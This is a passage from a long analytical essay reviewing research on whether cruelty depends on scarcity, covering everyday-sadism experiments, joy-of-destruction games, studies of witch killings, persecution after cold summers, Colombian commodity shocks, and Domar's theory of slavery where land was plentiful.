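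Choosing the grinder is also weak evidence that a student enjoys killing. A student who doesn't mind squashing insects might prefer it to scrubbing toilets. The researchers left out pleasant options because nearly everyone would have chosen them. The students' moods afterwards are more informative. Among students with high sadism scores, those who had killed bugs reported more pleasure than those who hadn't, while killing made no clear difference among students with low scores.

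In the second experiment, another 71 students played a game against an opponent who did not exist. Whoever pressed a button faster could blast the loser with noise for up to five seconds, at a level both players had set in advance. The opponent always chose zero, so the students had nothing to avenge. Thirty-two students could deliver a blast as soon as they won. The other 39 first had to count how often a certain letter appeared in two or three paragraphs of nonsense text, but they could skip both the counting and the blast.

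When hurting the opponent was easy, the strength of the blasts had a correlation of 0.57 with sadism scores and 0.62 with psychopathy, a trait that combines callousness with impulsive and antisocial behaviour. When students had to work for each blast, the correlation was 0.40 for sadism and 0.22 for psychopathy. Buckels and her co-authors concluded that only sadists would work for the chance to hurt an innocent person.

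The group is too small to show that, because chance could easily explain the gap between 0.40 and 0.22. When the researchers considered all the traits together, the link between sadism and working was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Judging by the published statistics, this calculation used only 27 of the 39 students. The letter counting was the study's closest test of whether people will make a sacrifice to be cruel, but unfortunately its result is the weakest. The victim was also a competitor, so some students may have blasted him as part of the game.

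### The pleasure and what follows it

In *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior*, Chester, DeWall and Enjaian (2019) later tested the link with many more people, 2,255 across eight studies. In some studies, participants chose how loudly and how long to play harsh noise into another person's headphones. In another, they chose how much hot sauce to give someone who hated spicy food. People with higher sadism scores were more aggressive. Chester writes in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that these people were often as harsh towards innocent people as towards those who had insulted or rejected them.

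In one of the studies, the researchers told half of the participants that their noise had given the other person a painful migraine, and the rest that it had been just a little annoying. People with high sadism scores reported more pleasure than others only if they believed they had caused a migraine. If they were told the noise had been just a little annoying, they reported less pleasure than people with low scores.

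This is the best evidence that the suffering itself attracts them, since both halves had done the same thing. It does not completely separate cruelty from power, however, because giving a stranger a migraine is a bigger effect than annoying him, and some people may enjoy having a big effect of any kind. An experimenter could tell these apart by adding a button that cures the stranger's headache and seeing whether the same people enjoy pressing it.

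The pleasure did not last. Soon after hurting someone, people with high sadism scores rated themselves sadder and angrier. Chester compares this to a hangover and suggests that sadists may look for another victim to feel better, as a heavy drinker has another drink. This is a guess, and someone who noticed the pattern might just as well decide to stop hurting people.

### Cruelty out of boredom

Pfattheicher, Lazarević and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression*, let people choose between cruelty and doing nothing. Young (2022), in *People behave more sadistically when they're bored*, describes how 129 people handed in their phones and watched a 20-minute film in a cubicle with a coffee grinder and three named maggots beside them. Participants could put the maggots through the grinder, which did not actually harm the maggots.

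Only 13 people used the grinder, and 12 of them were watching a film of a waterfall that the researchers had chosen because it was dull. The other was watching a documentary about the Alps. In the earlier study, more than half of the students killed bugs or helped kill them when the other jobs were unpleasant. The tasks differed in other ways too, but far fewer people seem to choose cruelty when they can sit still instead.

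Pfattheicher's team also had people watch dull or interesting videos and let them change a stranger's pay while they watched. When people could only cut the pay, boredom made them cut it more, whatever their sadism score. When they could also raise it, boredom led only those with high sadism scores to cut it more.

The researchers attribute the effect to a desire for novelty and excitement. If so, many of these people may not have wanted the stranger to lose money, and a harmless activity such as a crossword might have satisfied them as well. Their cruelty would then have been a way to relieve boredom, which people can feel even when they have plenty of goods.

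### Enjoying harm and not minding it

Someone who is indifferent to other people's suffering may hurt them whenever it is slightly convenient, and so look much like a sadist, who enjoys hurting people. Abundance should reduce the indifferent person's reasons to hurt anyone, since he already has all the goods he wants, without reducing the sadist's.

Questionnaires may not be able to distinguish everyday sadism from psychopathy. Blötner and Mokros (2023), in *The next distinction without a difference*, compared short questionnaires for the two and found that the traits they measure were almost perfectly correlated. Blötner, Spormann and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion in a follow-up, *Measures of Subclinical Psychopathy and Everyday Sadism are Still Redundant*. If so, the two scores measure nearly the same thing, and it means little that sadism scores predict aggression after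 researchers adjust for psychopathy.

*Disentangling Counter‐Empathy*, a 2025 study, suggests that everyday sadism scores reflect willingness to hurt people more than enjoyment of it. Participants read about situations in which someone suffered emotional harm. Their sadism scores had a correlation of 0.37 with willingness to cause similar harm, but only 0.13 with pleasure at reading about it. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation accounted for, so the scores accounted for less than 2% of the variation in pleasure at emotional harm, and about 5% when the harm was more general.

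This objection applies less to the migraine experiment, because an indifferent person would have had no reason to care whether the noise hurt. Indifference may also lead to enjoyment. Most people find a victim's fear upsetting, which makes them stop. *Psychopathy and Sadism*, a 2026 review, describes a theory that people who lack this reaction can more easily learn to enjoy harming others.

### Fighters who say they enjoyed violence

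Playing a loud noise to a stranger is very different from killing one, so some researchers have interviewed people who fought in wars to study "appetitive aggression", violence that a person finds exciting or pleasurable in itself. *Relations among appetitive aggression, post-traumatic stress and motives for demobilization*, a study of former Colombian combatants, distinguishes it from violence in self-defence or for resources or status.

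Köbach, Schaal and Elbert (2015) interviewed 213 former members of armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo for *Combat high or traumatic stress*. Those who had committed more kinds of violence tended to report more appetitive aggression (enjoyment of violence), but not more symptoms of trauma. A study of former fighters in Burundi, *Violent Offending Promotes Appetitive Aggression Rather than Posttraumatic Stress*, replicated this.

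Female fighters also report enjoying violence. *Appetitive Aggression in Women* concludes that this enjoyment probably depends more on how much violence a person has committed than on their sex. That is hard to reconcile with *Appetitive Aggression as a Resilience Factor against Trauma Disorders*, a study of German veterans of the Second World War, which treats the lust to kill as "a biological predisposition of men".

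Veterans interviewed after a war may boast or leave out whatever shames them, and the Germans were recalling events from more than sixty years earlier. The link between committing violence and enjoying it may also exist because people who enjoy violence commit more of it. The study of German veterans mentions conversations that the Allies recorded by wiretap, which also include accounts of enjoying violence. Men who don't know they are being recorded have no reason to please an interviewer, though they may still want to impress their comrades.

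Even an honest veteran may be describing something other than sadism. The same study quotes a soldier who said the excitement was "like the first time you go deer hunting". Hunters can love the chase without caring whether the deer suffers, and a soldier may enjoy danger, skill or victory in the same way. These fighters also had practical reasons for violence. *Growing up in armed groups*, a study of child soldiers in the Congo, notes that armed groups attacked people to get food, money and recruits. The interviews show that people can enjoy violence that also benefits them, but not whether they would have been violent if they had gained nothing.

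### Mice that work for a fight

Studying animals avoids the risk that people exaggerate in interviews, and it lets researchers control what the animals gain from a fight. *A critical role for cortical amygdala circuitry in shaping social encounters* describes a typical procedure, in which a mouse has eight trials a day for 16 days. If the mouse presses one lever, a door opens for 12 seconds and the experimenter pushes in a weaker mouse of the same sex. A second lever does nothing, so the researchers can check that the mouse isn't pressing levers at random.

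*Operant social self-administration in male CD1 mice* (Lee, Venniro and colleagues, 2024) reports that these mice will press a lever to attack a weaker male "under certain conditions". The attacker gets no food or mate for winning, so the fight itself can be a reward, in the psychologist's sense of something an animal will work to get.

Researchers commonly begin by finding out which mice want to fight. For *Attack Repertoires in Outbred Male CD1-Mice Are Associated with Nucleus Accumbens Neuroligin-2*, they put an intruder into each male's cage for ten minutes on three consecutive days and recorded whether the resident attacked. A mouse might also press the lever because it wants company, as Lee's team trained males to press for contact with a familiar cagemate. Researchers therefore have to watch what the mouse does once the door opens.

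These experiments are better evidence of a taste for dominance than of sadism. A sadist enjoys another's suffering, but a mouse may want to chase and beat a rival without any idea of what the rival feels. The experiments do show that hunger and other material needs are not the only possible motives for an attack.

### How many perpetrators are sadists

The social psychologist Roy Baumeister argued in *Evil* (1997) that sadists commit only a small part of the world's violence. He estimated that roughly one in twenty perpetrators enjoy hurting people, and he thought "pure evil", in which someone brutalises innocent people for pleasure, was largely a myth. He attributed most violence to ordinary motives such as ambition, fear and pride, and said it often began when people lost self-control or gave in to a group.

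Baumeister based his figure on research on violence and on accounts by murderers, rapists and torturers, so it is an informed guess that could be wrong in either direction. Victims tend to believe that their attackers enjoyed hurting them. Perpetrators have good reason to say that they were angry or following orders, and Baumeister relied a good deal on their accounts.

Sadists could also cause a disproportionate share of the harm. Suppose that 5 of every 100 perpetrators are sadists, and that each commits ten times as many cruel acts as each of the others. The sadists would then commit 50 of every 145 acts, or about a third. The tenfold difference is invented, but people who enjoy an activity usually repeat it.

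Baumeister also thought that people can come to enjoy cruelty they disliked at first. *The root causes of evil*, a course page on his work, explains this with the opponent-process theory of emotion, in which the body counters a strong feeling with an opposite one to return to normal. A new parachutist feels terror during the jump and elation after landing. With practice the elation grows or the terror fades, until jumping is mostly a pleasure. Similarly, a guard might feel sick while beating his first prisoner and relieved afterwards. If the relief gets stronger each time, he may eventually look forward to the beatings.

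Reports from the Congo fit this fairly well. According to *Aggression inoculates against PTSD symptom severity*, former child soldiers and other fighters said that violence frightened them at first but became normal with repetition. Many later found it exciting, as the study of child soldiers also describes.

Chester's results fit the theory less well. It predicts distress during the act and relief afterwards, but his participants with high sadism scores felt pleasure during the act and distress afterwards. They may have liked hurting others from the start, in which case the theory would apply to a different group.

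If Baumeister is right that people can come to enjoy hurting others through repetition, it may be more useful to ask what someone has been doing for the past ten years than whether he is a sadist. A torturer could take the job for the pay and later keep hurting people because he enjoys it. Having plenty might have kept him from taking the job, but it would not take away the enjoyment he had since developed.

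### Violence that feels morally right

The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai proposed a third motive in *Virtuous Violence* (2014). They argued that most violent people believe they are doing what is right, or even their duty, and are not seeking gain or pleasure. For example, a father may beat his son for defying him because he thinks a good father must, and a man may kill his brother's murderer because he thinks he owes it to his brother.

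Fiske and Rai connected violence to four kinds of relationship that people everywhere feel obliged to maintain. People may use violence to keep a group united and pure, to uphold a hierarchy, to get even, or to make a punishment proportionate to an offence. Fiske and Rai supported the theory with history, anthropology and perpetrators' own accounts from many cultures. Some of the most persuasive cases involve people who hate what they are doing but do it anyway. A father who weeps as he kills his daughter for dishonouring the family is very unlikely to enjoy it, and he may gain little beyond his neighbours' approval.

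That approval makes the theory hard to test, because a man who turns violent for fear of his neighbours' contempt is also protecting his rank. Perpetrators have good reason to invent a moral excuse afterwards. If any violence that someone considers justified counts as moral, very little violence is excluded, since even robbers often say their victims deserved it.

Rai and two other psychologists, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham, reported some experimental support in 2017. They found that people were more willing to harm others for gain when they saw the victims as less than human, but no more willing to harm them for moral reasons. That makes sense if the purpose of moral harm is to punish a wrong, because punishment needs a victim who can feel pain and understand the reason for it.

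Moral motives and pleasure can also go together. Quansah and Gagnon (2023), in *Toward an Integrative Approach to the Study of Positive-Affect-Related Aggression*, point out that even very nonviolent people can enjoy revenge. *Understanding Sadism*, an online essay, defines sadism as an intrinsic preference for more suffering, even one that applies only in certain circumstances. Someone who wants only murderers to suffer, and wants it for its own sake, is a sadist under that definition, but under the one used here he is a sadist only if he enjoys their suffering.

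Revenge can feel good even when it hurts the wrong person. In *Emotional Regulation of Displaced Aggression in Provocative Situations*, a small study of junior high school students, pupils felt better after attacking an innocent opponent, but only if somebody else had strongly provoked them first. This looks more like venting anger than seeking justice.

Baumeister also emphasized moral motives. According to the course page, a chapter he wrote with Kathleen Vohs (2004) lists four roots of evil: material gain, wounded pride, sadism and the belief that one is serving a good cause. The belief in a good cause has caused the most deaths. Abundance would weaken the motive of gain, but it would not change the mind of someone who thinks that heretics deserve to burn.

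### Whether the motive exists and how strong it is

Some people almost certainly enjoy hurting others who have done them no harm, because it is hard to explain otherwise why they enjoyed the noise only if they thought it had given someone a migraine. This refutes the claim that all cruelty is a means to scarce goods, but it doesn't show that sadism causes much of the world's cruelty, and Baumeister's estimate suggests that it doesn't.

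Sadism scores vary by degree, so how common sadism is depends partly on the cutoff used. Most people who get slight pleasure from another person's pain will never act on it. The number who act also depends on what else they could be doing, as it did for the people who watched the dull waterfall. Most of these experiments used students or online volunteers, so the results may not apply to people who seek high office.

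The strength of the motive is even less certain. Pikulina and Tergiman could measure how much people would pay for power because they offered it at many prices. Buckels's students gave up only a few minutes, and the bug killers gave up nothing of value, since the alternative was a chore such as cleaning a toilet. An experimenter could measure sadism similarly, by charging people increasing sums for the chance to hurt a stranger who never finds out who did it. Without such a measurement, we can't tell whether a typical sadist would risk much to hurt people or would do it only when it was easy and safe.

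## Whether scarcity makes people harsher and plenty makes them gentler

Economists have a game that resembles this experiment. People can pay to make a stranger lose money, and the stranger never learns who did it. Researchers have run it in places where goods are scarce and places where they are less so, to see whether scarcity makes people harsher. To study violence, a more serious harm, they have looked at droughts, cold summers and swings in world prices, which made people poorer or richer at times nobody chose.

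### The joy-of-destruction game

Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh introduced the game in *The pleasure of being nasty* (2008). Two players each receive some money and simultaneously decide how much of the other's to destroy. Neither gains anything by destroying it. Players also had no unfair split to correct. Jeon and Mago explain in their review of such games, *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (2026), that both players could expect the same amount, and that those who happened to receive less did not destroy more.

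When players always found out what their partner had done, they destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions, and less often as the rounds went by. In another version, a random draw could also destroy money, so victims couldn't tell whether their partner was to blame. Players then destroyed money almost 40% of the time, and this rate did not fall. Improbable Research's *The pleasure of being nasty* (2016) reprints the researchers' explanation that players stopped destroying money openly because they feared retaliation.

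Destruction was free in that game, so the result doesn't show that people would give anything up to harm a stranger. In 2011, Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann ran a single-round game in which players had to pay to destroy money and could destroy five times what they paid. When people could hide what they did, 25.8% paid, compared with 10% when they couldn't. Jeon and Mago also cite a 2025 meta-analysis, which found that people destroy money about 30% of the time when they can.

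Some people destroy a partner's money because they expect the same treatment. This was true of 56.3% of those who destroyed money secretly in Abbink and Herrmann's game. Burning a partner's money doesn't protect one's own, so they seem to have been retaliating in advance. In other games, a first strike does protect the person who makes it. In one, the rate of destruction was 77.8% when either player could pay to disable the other, and zero when only one could. In a simpler version, about half of the players struck first if both could, and 4% did if only one could. When the researchers offered a shield, most of those who had struck chose it instead, much as a good defence reduces the reason to attack in the security dilemma.

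Games in which only one player can destroy money come closest to measuring harm that isn't motivated by fear. The share of players who destroy money in these games ranges from zero to 15.5%. Jeon, Mago and a colleague ran one in which about 11% of a group of Americans cut the income of a stranger they knew nothing about. Doing so cost them nothing, so some may have done it idly.

These rates also change easily. In one experiment, 22% of participants destroyed money, but none of those who had hugged beforehand did. In another, people destroyed less when they had something else to do. This fits the finding that people watching a dull film were more likely to grind maggots.

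### Herders on good and poor pasture

Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2013), in *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation*, ran the game with Nama herders in the dry south of Namibia. Plants grow fairly well in one part of the region, where rocky ground lets rain soak in, but the soil is worse in another. Satellite images showed 400 to 800 kilograms of plant growth per hectare in the first area and less than 100 in the second, in all but two seasons over more than twenty years. Both areas had about the same number of people per square kilometre, so herders on the worse soil had much less grazing each.

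Sixty people from each area played once, without knowing who their partner was. Each had 10 Namibian dollars, about a quarter of a day's wage, and could pay one dollar to destroy five of their partner's. Forty percent of people from the area with poor pasture did so, compared with 23.3% from the area with good pasture. The first rate is about 1.7 times the second, though the researchers describe it as twice as high. If the areas didn't differ, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 8% of the time, or about 4% counting only gaps in the direction the researchers predicted. This evidence is suggestive, but another study could easily overturn it.

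The researchers also asked the herders whether they had expected their partner to destroy money. The percentages in the paper imply roughly these numbers:

| Players who destroyed money | Poor pasture | Good pasture |
|---|---|---|
| Expected their partner to do so | 14 of 15 | 11 of 16 |
| Did not expect it | 10 of 45 | 3 of 44 |
| All players | 24 of 60 | 14 of 60 |

About as many herders on the poor pasture as on the good one expected others to destroy their money, so scarcity does not seem to have made them more afraid of one another. Most of the gap in destruction comes from herders who expected no harm. Ten of them destroyed money on the poor pasture and three on the good one. But the herders stated their expectations only after they had chosen, and those who had just destroyed a neighbour's money had a reason to claim they had feared the same.

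The researchers think it unlikely that harsher people had settled on the worse land, because herders need permission to move and nobody reported any migration in the previous ten years. The two groups also shared a language, a religion and a way of life. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for quarrels, friendships and family ties within the groups. It also remained after they adjusted for the size of each person's herd, so personal poverty doesn't seem to explain it.

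Rank may have mattered. Players with herds among the largest in their group of six destroyed less than those with herds among the smallest, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers looked only at people who lived mainly by farming.

A more serious weakness is that the study compares only two areas. However many people it tested in each, any other difference between the areas could explain the result. For example, 67% of livestock owners on the good pasture kept cattle, compared with about 12% on the poor pasture. Comparing twenty areas would be much more convincing. Within each area, people who rated their own pasture as poor did destroy more money, but only six people on the good pasture rated it poor, and three of them destroyed money.

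The herders on poor land were no less willing to help one another. In another game, groups of three could pay into a common fund, and each dollar paid in gave every member 50 cents. Herders on the poor pasture paid in $4.73 on average, and those on the good pasture paid in $4.45. Of the 38 people who had destroyed a partner's money, 37 also contributed to the fund, so it would be wrong to divide the herders into kind people and cruel people.

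Prediger and colleagues suggest that people cooperate when everyone can gain, but worry about falling behind when nobody can. If they are right, shortage makes people care more about their position relative to others, which leads them to destroy a neighbour's money.

Other field studies give mixed support. Jeon and Mago report that Syrian refugees in a Jordanian camp were more likely to destroy other people's money if they lived in districts with fewer facilities. But in another study, there was more destruction in places with better access to markets, particularly where religious norms or community punishment were weak. Markets usually make goods easier to get, so scarcity doesn't easily explain this result.

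### Bad harvests and witch killings

*Poverty and Witch Killing* (Miguel, 2005) examines murders in 67 villages in Meatu, a poor farming district in western Tanzania. Between 1992 and 2002, villagers there killed 65 people as witches. Nearly all the victims were women, their average age was about 58, and the killers were typically relatives. When a village had a drought or flood, average income was about a quarter lower and witch murders doubled. Other murders did not change, which makes a general breakdown of order an unlikely explanation.

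Villagers mostly say that witches are killed for causing illness and death. But families didn't kill more witches during epidemics, as they should have if they were looking for someone to blame for a disaster. Miguel concludes that lost income is a more likely cause. An old woman who can do little farm work still eats her household's food, and an accusation of witchcraft makes it acceptable to kill her or drive her out. About three quarters of the murders happened between February and July, when food is short.

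The killers weren't necessarily starving. Many of the murders came in June and July, when some of the new harvest was in and maize was cheap enough for even the poorest households to buy. When Miguel allows for years that were bad across the whole district, the main estimate falls by about a third and could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

Most of the murders happened in years of ordinary rain. Drought or flood affected 18% of the years in the data. If witch murders were twice as common in those years, the share that occurred in them was:

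(0.18 × 2) ÷ (0.18 × 2 + 0.82 × 1) ≈ 31%

The other 69% happened without any unusual loss of income from the weather. People in Meatu were very poor even in ordinary years, spending an average of $197 each per year, so poverty may have contributed to these murders too. But many parts of Tanzania are poor and dry, and about two thirds of the country's reported witch killings took place in regions where the Sukuma people live, which have only 12% of the population. Poverty seems to lead to these murders mainly where people believe in witches.

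If old women are killed as witches because of what they cost their families, pensions should protect them. Miguel notes that witch killings in one South African province fell dramatically after the government introduced old-age pensions in the early 1990s. But apartheid ended at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much the pensions contributed.

### Cold summers and the persecution of Jews

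In *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks*, Anderson, Johnson and Koyama used weather in a similar way to study Europe between 1100 and 1800. They matched 1,366 expulsions and violent attacks on Jews with temperatures estimated from tree rings and other records. In an average five-year period, a city with a Jewish community had about a 2% chance of persecuting it. If the previous five growing seasons had been a third of a degree colder than usual, the chance rose to between 3% and 3.5%.

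The national expulsions from Spain in 1492 and Portugal in 1497 account for a good part of this increase. Without them, the probability rises only to about 2.5%. When the researchers used yearly data and adjusted for changes that affected all of Europe at once, they could not rule out that the effect was due to chance.

One explanation for the link between cold weather and the persecution of Jews is the arrangement that protected Jewish communities. Rulers shielded Jews from attack largely because they could tax Jewish moneylenders, and both peasants and nobles often resented this arrangement. When harvests failed, a weak ruler either could not stop a mob or seized the community's wealth himself. France readmitted its Jews in 1315, just as a run of disastrous harvests began. In 1320 a peasant movement known as the Shepherds' Crusade attacked Jews across the south. The king tried to protect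 them, but massacres occurred wherever his authority was weak. Across the whole period studied, cold weather increased the risk of persecution about twice as much in weak states as in strong ones.

The attackers had more than one motive. They looted, and people at the time wrote that men who owed money to Jews had urged them on. Many attackers also believed that Jews had caused their misfortunes. Bad harvests can explain why an attack came in a particular decade, but not why the mob chose Jews.

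After about 1600, cold summers no longer led to persecution. Anderson and colleagues think this was partly because stronger states protected minorities and better-connected markets moved grain to places that lacked it. They also consider changes in religious attitudes and the movement of many Jewish communities to eastern Europe. If stronger states did break the link, shortages need not lead to persecution where someone is able and willing to prevent it.

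### Coffee, oil and violence in Colombia

The studies of Tanzania and medieval Europe suggest that people become more violent when they get poorer. In Colombia's civil war, they also became more violent in places that got richer. In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Dube and Vargas (2013) compared towns that produced different goods, whose world prices changed for reasons that had little to do with the war. They found that when the price of coffee collapsed in the 1990s, wages fell more and violence rose more in towns that grew a lot of coffee. When the price of oil went up, local governments in the oil region had more money, and violence rose there too. They found the same pattern in six other sectors.

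Dube and Vargas attribute the difference between coffee and oil to who receives the money. Picking coffee takes many workers, so a fall in its price cuts their wages, and armed groups can recruit them for less. Economists call this the opportunity cost effect, because people who fight give up the wages they could have earned. Oil fields employ few people but bring revenue to local governments. In an earlier draft, Dube and Vargas (2007) argue that more revenue gives armed groups more to seize, and they call this effect rapacity.

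Suppose a labourer can earn 10 a day on a farm or 8 a day looting with an armed group. He stays on the farm. If the price of coffee falls and his wage drops to 6, he earns more by looting. The same is true if the price of oil rises and looting brings in 14 while his wage stays at 10. If both his wage and the loot doubled, to 20 and 16, he would stay on the farm. Whether growth makes a place more peaceful therefore depends on whether it raises wages or the gains from looting more.

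The oil result fits quite well with the view that people seek power to get scarce goods, even though violence rose with wealth. Oil money was concentrated in the town hall and scarce elsewhere, so anyone who wanted a share had more reason to take control of the town. Violence rose where wealth was concentrated in one place, as the idea of economic defensibility predicts. Under abundance, neither effect would give people much reason to fight.

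Armed groups also use violence for practical ends, such as frightening a mayor into handing over the budget. The Colombian figures measure only the amount of violence, so we can't use them to judge whether anyone enjoyed it.

### Whether affluence softens values

Inglehart expected values to take a generation or more to adjust to changes in wealth. From 1970 he tested his theory by asking people to pick the two most important of four goals: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government and protecting free speech. He called those who picked order and prices materialists, and those who picked the other two postmaterialists. In Western Europe, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about four to one at the start, but by 2000 the groups were about the same size. Younger people were more often postmaterialists, and many of them kept these priorities as they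 aged.

Inglehart and the political scientist Christian Welzel later compared dozens of countries in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005). They reported that people in richer countries were generally more tolerant of minorities, more trusting and more likely to expect a say in how they were governed. In 2015, they and Bi Puranen also found that people were less willing to fight for their country where such values had spread.

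These patterns are large and fairly consistent, but it's hard to know whether wealth causes them. Rich countries also tend to have more schooling, safer streets and older democracies, any of which could make people more tolerant. The monarchies of the Persian Gulf became rich by selling oil but still allow their citizens few political rights. Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt pointed out in 1991 that when inflation falls, fewer people choose fighting rising prices from Inglehart's four goals, so some people will count as postmaterialists even if their values haven't changed.

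People can also be tolerant, approving of free speech and equal rights, and still love being in charge. Surveys of the general public are therefore better evidence of how much bullying a society will put up with than of what its most ambitious members want.

Studies of leadership also bear on what people will put up with. In 2017 Lou Safra and colleagues reported that children and adults who had experienced more childhood hardship preferred leaders with more dominant-looking faces. Data from a large European survey also linked childhood poverty to support for strong leaders. The same year, Hemant Kakkar and Niro Sivanathan analysed data on more than 140,000 people in 69 countries. They found that people were more likely to favour a dominant leader over one they respected and admired when the economy was uncertain, apparently because they felt they had little control over their lives.

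Scarcity could therefore put domineering people in power without making anyone more domineering, if frightened voters prefer such candidates. Abundance might then lead to fewer cruel rulers even if it didn't change the motives of people who seek power, at least in countries where the public has a say in who rules.

The evidence on childhood may not show an effect of poverty itself. Poor parents may pass on their political views or raise their children more strictly, and adults who are unhappy now may remember their childhoods as harder than they were. To isolate that effect, researchers would need to follow children whose families became richer by luck, as the Swedish lottery study did for life satisfaction.

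### The authoritarian turn in rich countries

Affluence does not seem to make people reliably less authoritarian. Roberto Foa and Yascha Mounk (2016) reported that the share of Americans who thought it would be good to have a strong leader who did not have to bother with parliament or elections rose from 24% in 1995 to 32% in 2011. The country had become considerably richer over that period. They added that wealthy Americans, once the least attracted to such a leader, had become slightly more attracted than others. Other researchers, including Welzel, thought Foa and Mounk made too much of small changes in a few countries.

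Inglehart still thought insecurity was an important cause. He and Pippa Norris argued in *Cultural Backlash* (2019) that older and more conservative people were reacting against the spread of liberal values, and that economic insecurity made the reaction stronger. Average income can rise while many people's wages stand still and their jobs become less secure. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because its defenders can say that people felt insecure in any rich country with an authoritarian movement.

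Fear of losing rank is another possible explanation. The political scientist Diana Mutz surveyed the same Americans in 2012 and 2016 and reported in 2018 that changes in their personal finances had little to do with who switched to Donald Trump. Worry that white Americans, or the United States as a whole, were losing their dominant position explained more. The sociologist Stephen Morgan reanalysed her data and argued that they could not be used to separate this worry from economic interests. If Mutz is right, more goods would not have reassured these voters, because they feared losing rank.

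### What scarcity changes

Scarcity probably increases cruelty. Each study has weaknesses, but the ones in Namibia, Tanzania and medieval Europe used different methods, and all found more harm where or when people had less. The increases ranged from about 25% to 100%. But sudden wealth can have the same effect when it is easy to steal, as in Colombia.

Scarcity may also be necessary for some kinds of cruelty. A family that could easily feed an elderly aunt would have much less reason to call her a witch and kill her. This would be true even if the killers sincerely believed in witchcraft, since people often find it easier to believe what suits them.

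It is less likely that all cruelty depends on scarcity. Nearly a quarter of the herders on good pasture paid to destroy a neighbour's money. They were poor by the standards of most countries, so their behaviour doesn't show what people do when they have plenty. The Americans in the one-sided game were better off and had nothing to fear from the stranger, but about one in nine still cut his income. The experiments on sadism also found people in rich countries who enjoyed causing pain.

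None of these people lived in abundance, as even comfortable Americans worry about rent and medical bills. Researchers have mostly compared severe poverty with milder poverty, or one middle-income worry with another. Suppose that moving from poor to good pasture reduces destruction from 40% to 23%. A further improvement of the same size might reduce it to 6%, if each step cuts the rate by the same number of percentage points, or to about 13%, if each step cuts it by the same proportion. The first pattern would soon bring the rate to zero and the second never would, but we can't tell from two data points which is right.

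## Slavery and forced labour where resources were plentiful

Some past societies had more land or fish than they could use, which brought them closer to plenty than the Namibian herders. In several of them, people still enslaved their neighbours. Economists reconcile this with the view that people seek power only to get scarce goods by arguing that plentiful land makes workers scarce.

### Why free land can lead to bondage

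The Dutch scholar Herman Nieboer argued in 1900 that slavery and serfdom occur where anyone can find land to live on, because nobody there needs to work for a master. The economist Evsey Domar revived the idea with a simple model in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969). He claimed that a farming society can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but never all three.

Suppose a family can grow 100 sacks of grain a year on its own farm and needs 40 to survive. If good land is free, a landowner who wants to hire the family has to offer at least 100 sacks, or the family will farm for itself. The family would grow only 100 sacks for him too, so he would have nothing left. If the law forbids the family to leave, he can give it 40 sacks and keep 60.

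Now suppose the population grows until no free land is left. Each family grows 80 sacks on average, but adding one more family to an estate raises its harvest by only 45. Families compete for places, so the landowner can hire them for about 45 sacks each and keep 35 without using force. Binding them to the estate would bring him at most another 5 sacks per family, which might not pay for the overseers. Domar concluded that bondage is most certain to end when free people are so poor that they cost little more than slaves.

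He took the idea from Russian history. In 1550 Russian peasants were free, and a century later they were serfs. The government was fighting long wars and gave its soldiers estates because it could not support them from taxes. An estate was worth little without people to work it, and peasants were leaving for the better soil along the Volga, which Russia began to conquer in 1552. The conquests gave Russia more land but made peasants harder to keep. The soldiers wanted the government to stop peasants from moving, and it gradually did.

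Free land doesn't always lead to forced labour. The northern United States had plenty of it, and most people there worked family farms. Domar's model explains why landowners would want to bind workers, but not whether they would succeed. He accepted that it could not predict when a government would take the landowners' side.

### Why serfdom did not return after the Black Death

The plague that reached western Europe in the late 1340s killed perhaps a third or more of the population and left many farms empty. By Domar's reasoning, landowners should have bound the survivors more tightly. They tried in England, but serfdom declined there and in much of western Europe. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* reports several economic historians' explanation that vacant farms and town workshops gave peasants somewhere else to go. The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that population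 could not be the cause, because serfdom later grew harsher in eastern Europe, where labour was also scarce.

Domar admitted that his hypothesis was of little use in explaining late fourteenth-century England. He wondered whether landowners had switched to sheep, which need few workers, but wool exports fell by 27% between 1350 and 1400. He thought a political explanation more likely, in which landowners could not unite behind a ban on peasants moving because those who had lost most of their peasants hoped to attract others from neighbouring estates.

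In 2011 the economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky proposed a model in which scarce labour has two opposite effects. It makes each worker more valuable to a master, but it also improves what the worker can get by leaving. To see how the second effect can outweigh the first, suppose the bound family could earn 100 sacks elsewhere but would get nothing if caught running away. If their chance of escape is 20%, running is worth 20 sacks on average, so they stay for 40. If labour is just as scarce but towns and rival lords shelter runaways, raising the chance to 80%, running is worth 80. The lord then has to let them keep 80 sacks and gains only 20 by binding them.

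Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right?*, tested Domar's hypothesis on 11,349 Bohemian serf villages in 1757. On balance, landlords used more coercion where there was more land per worker, as he expected, though the effect weakened as land became more plentiful. All the villages belonged to one serf society, so differences between countries' political systems cannot explain the result. For the same reason, the study does little to explain why England and Russia diverged. *Contagious Coercion* (2023), a study of plagues and serfdom in the Baltic region, notes that competing work outside the estates can weaken or even reverse the effect of scarce labour.

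Domar's hypothesis therefore holds in a weaker form. Plentiful land gives landowners a reason to bind workers, but their success depends on whether workers can escape and which side the government supports. This fits the view that power is a means of getting scarce goods, since labour was scarce.

### Salmon and slaves on the Northwest Coast

The Northwest Coast of North America, from Alaska to the north-western United States, is a harder test, because people there had nobles and slaves but no farms. They lived mainly on salmon and other fish, and caught enough in spring and summer to spend much of the winter on ceremonies. Households of one or two hundred people had hereditary ranks of nobles, commoners and slaves, according to *Many Seasons Ago*, a paper on why some foragers kept slaves and their neighbours did not (Graeber and Wengrow, 2018). Slaves may have made up as much as a quarter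 of the population in some groups.

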